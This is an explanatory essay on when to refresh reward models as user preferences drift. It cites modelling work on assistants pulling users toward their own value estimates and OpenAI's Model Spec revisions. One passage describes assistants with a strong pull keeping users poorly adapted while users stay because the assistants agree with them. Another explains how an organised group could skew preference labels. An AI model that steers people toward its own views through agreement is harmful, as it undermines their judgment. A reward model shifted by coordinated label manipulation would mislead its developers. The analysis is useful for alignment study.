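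Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings. Their limit applies when each new period's data change the model's error rate by at most $L$. If a retraining costs as much as an error rate of $a$ for one period, the best schedule over $T$ periods has at most $T-\sqrt{a/L}$ retrainings. Over 12 monthly periods, with $L$ at one percentage point and $a$ at 0.25, the limit is seven. If $a$ is 1.5, no retraining is worthwhile.

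The correct labels in these experiments were free, but a company testing a reward model has to pay people for them, and slow drift is very expensive to detect. In the main example of steady drift, the best time to refresh is when about 5% of pairs have reversed. Most of those pairs are close calls, on which people's choices were nearly random anyway, so a reward model with 72.4% accuracy, like InstructGPT's, would lose only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. A company would need more than 300,000 judgments in each test to detect such a drop reliably.

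A sudden shift is much easier to detect. A turn of 0.5 radians would lower the same model's accuracy by about three points, which a company could detect with roughly 3,000 judgments. Suppose such a shift happens once every two years and a monthly test always finds it. Testing is then cheaper than the best fixed refresh schedule as long as each test costs less than about two thirds as much as a refresh.

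It is therefore sensible to schedule regular refreshes for slow drift and use tests to detect sudden shifts. The more a refresh costs, the further preferences can move before one is worthwhile, and the more useful tests become for slow drift too. If $c$ were 1 instead of 0.05, the best time to refresh would be after about four months, when accuracy would have dropped by two points and 6,500 judgments would be enough to detect the drop. The test should use fixed reference pairs, because new requests could lower accuracy even if preferences hadn't changed.

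### When users adapt to the assistant

The calculation so far assumes that the assistant doesn't affect people's preferences. In the DeepMind model of changing norms, the assistant also pulls users towards its own estimate of their values, and the gap between user and assistant settles at $v/\lambda$, the speed of social change divided by the assistant's updating rate. This gap doesn't depend on $\alpha$, the strength of the pull, so a company that measures only how well its assistant matches its users can't tell how much the assistant is holding them back.

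Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, a stronger pull always increases the combined error of user and assistant. They also simulate sudden shifts and count the steps people need to regain 90% of their earlier utility, a measure of how well their values fit their circumstances. Recovery times rise sharply when the pull $\alpha$ is above 0.25 and $\lambda$ is below 0.1. In a test with an especially large shift, people under a weak pull ($\alpha=0.1$) recovered quickly. Those under a strong pull ($\alpha=0.5$) remained badly adapted but kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them.

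Their equations make it possible to calculate how fast people recover. For a single user who learns from experience at rate $w$, the slowest part of the recovery shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\rho}$ at each step, where $\rho$ is the smaller solution of

$$\rho^2-(\alpha+\lambda+w)\rho+\lambda w=0$$

The table shows $1/\rho$, the number of steps it takes to close about 63% of the remaining gap, with $w$ at the paper's default of 0.05. A user with no assistant needs 20 steps.

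| Strength of pull | Fast updating ($\lambda=0.5$) | Medium ($\lambda=0.1$) | Slow ($\lambda=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\alpha=0.1$) | 24 | 46 | 314 |
| Strong ($\alpha=0.5$) | 41 | 128 | 1,118 |

An assistant with little influence can update more slowly than one that people rely on for most of their information. The steps don't correspond to days or months, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $w$ for real users, so the table can't be used to set a schedule.

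Tomašev and colleagues also consider an assistant that weakens its influence on users when they are poorly adapted. If the assistant kept updating slowly, this only partly worked, because its outdated estimate later pulled people back. It worked better when the assistant also updated faster during the shift. But both adjustments depend on knowing how far people are from the values that suit their circumstances, which a real assistant would have to guess from indirect signs.

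All these results assume that social conditions define the best values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant tied to older preferences might protect people from them. In that case, the long recovery times in the table would be an advantage. The model can be used to estimate how much harm slow updating does if a change is good, but people have to judge separately whether it is.

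### Changes not worth following

Some apparent changes are only noise. In the DeepMind model the assistant observes its user's values perfectly, but real judgments vary from day to day. Suppose each reading has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving out the assistant's influence on the user, its expected squared error is then roughly

$$\Big(\frac v\lambda\Big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{2}$$

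which is lowest when $\lambda^3=4v^2/\sigma^2$. With $v$ at 0.01 and $\sigma$ at 0.3, the best updating rate is about 0.16, and a rate of 0.5 more than doubles the squared error. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that rapid updates could make an assistant's behaviour swing back and forth.

Fashions are real changes in preference, but many end too soon to be worth following. Suppose people like a new style for six months, and a refresh takes three months from the first labels to release. The assistant lacks the style for the first three months, then keeps it for three months after people have tired of it. Its style is wrong for six months, the same as if the company had ignored the fashion, and the company has paid for two refreshes. Following a fashion helps only if it lasts more than twice as long as a refresh takes.

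Frequent refreshes also give people more opportunities to manipulate the assistant. Suppose 60% of ordinary users prefer answer A to answer B, and an organised group always votes for B. The group needs to supply only a sixth of the labels to produce a tie. If the company pooled labels from several years, the group would have to keep this up for much longer. A company that refreshes whenever votes shift suddenly would be especially vulnerable, because a campaign produces such a shift. It can reduce the risk by checking whether people it has recruited itself show the same change.

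The most serious objection is that refreshing a reward model could weaken safeguards. If users gradually become more tolerant of answers that help with dangerous requests, a model retrained on their newer preferences will become more permissive without anyone deciding that it should. An overcautious answer usually wastes someone's time, while a dangerous one may do irreversible harm. A company could therefore refresh preferences about style on a schedule and change judgments about dangerous requests only after an explicit review. But a safeguard could then outlast its reason, as with the rule that an assistant shouldn't quote air fares.

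### Rewriting the principles instead

A developer can make such changes explicit by writing them down. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. It argues that published rules constrain change because the company has to make any change openly. Nobody gets a comparable notice when a reward model learns a different preference from a new batch of labels.

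In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people make their own decisions, and care about those affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want.

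Rewriting a principle is much cheaper than collecting thousands of new comparisons, because a company can give the new wording to an AI judge and have it relabel old pairs of answers. Under the formula for steady drift, an update that costs an eighth as much is worth making twice as often. But new wording corrects only what its writers have noticed and can describe. If users have grown tired of a phrase and nobody at the company knows it, nobody will write a principle about it. The AI judge may also be out of date, like any frozen judge.

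Written principles also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a guideline that told models to show their working before answering hard calculations, which newer models do without being told. OpenAI tries to write its guidelines zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and admits that training may lag behind revisions. In its tests of how well models follow the guidelines, older models score lower partly because they learned from earlier rules.

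A revision changes nothing for users until the company trains a model on it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect the October text and that the company was exploring new training methods. The revision may also have changed less than its new structure suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with hard cases.

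If a company never revises its principles, they can hold people back more than a slow reward model does. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model with a fixed set of values, $C$, that pulls on the assistant's estimate with strength $w_c$. When users' values are steady, the estimate settles at

$$M=\frac{\lambda V+w_cC}{\lambda+w_c}$$

where $V$ is the user's values. With $w_c$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ all at 0.1 and $w$ at 0.05, the user ends up halfway between the values that suit current conditions and those in the document. An assistant that keeps learning from its users eventually follows steady change at a constant distance. With a fixed document, the distance keeps growing as conditions move away from it. This is the purpose of a hard rule against helping with weapons, but it would be a poor way to handle tone.

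Retiring detailed style guidance removes the risk that its rules about tone will go out of date. But the assistant still has to choose a tone when the user hasn't asked for one, and it will rely on what it learned in training, including from old preference comparisons. The age of the reward model therefore matters more when there are fewer written rules about style.
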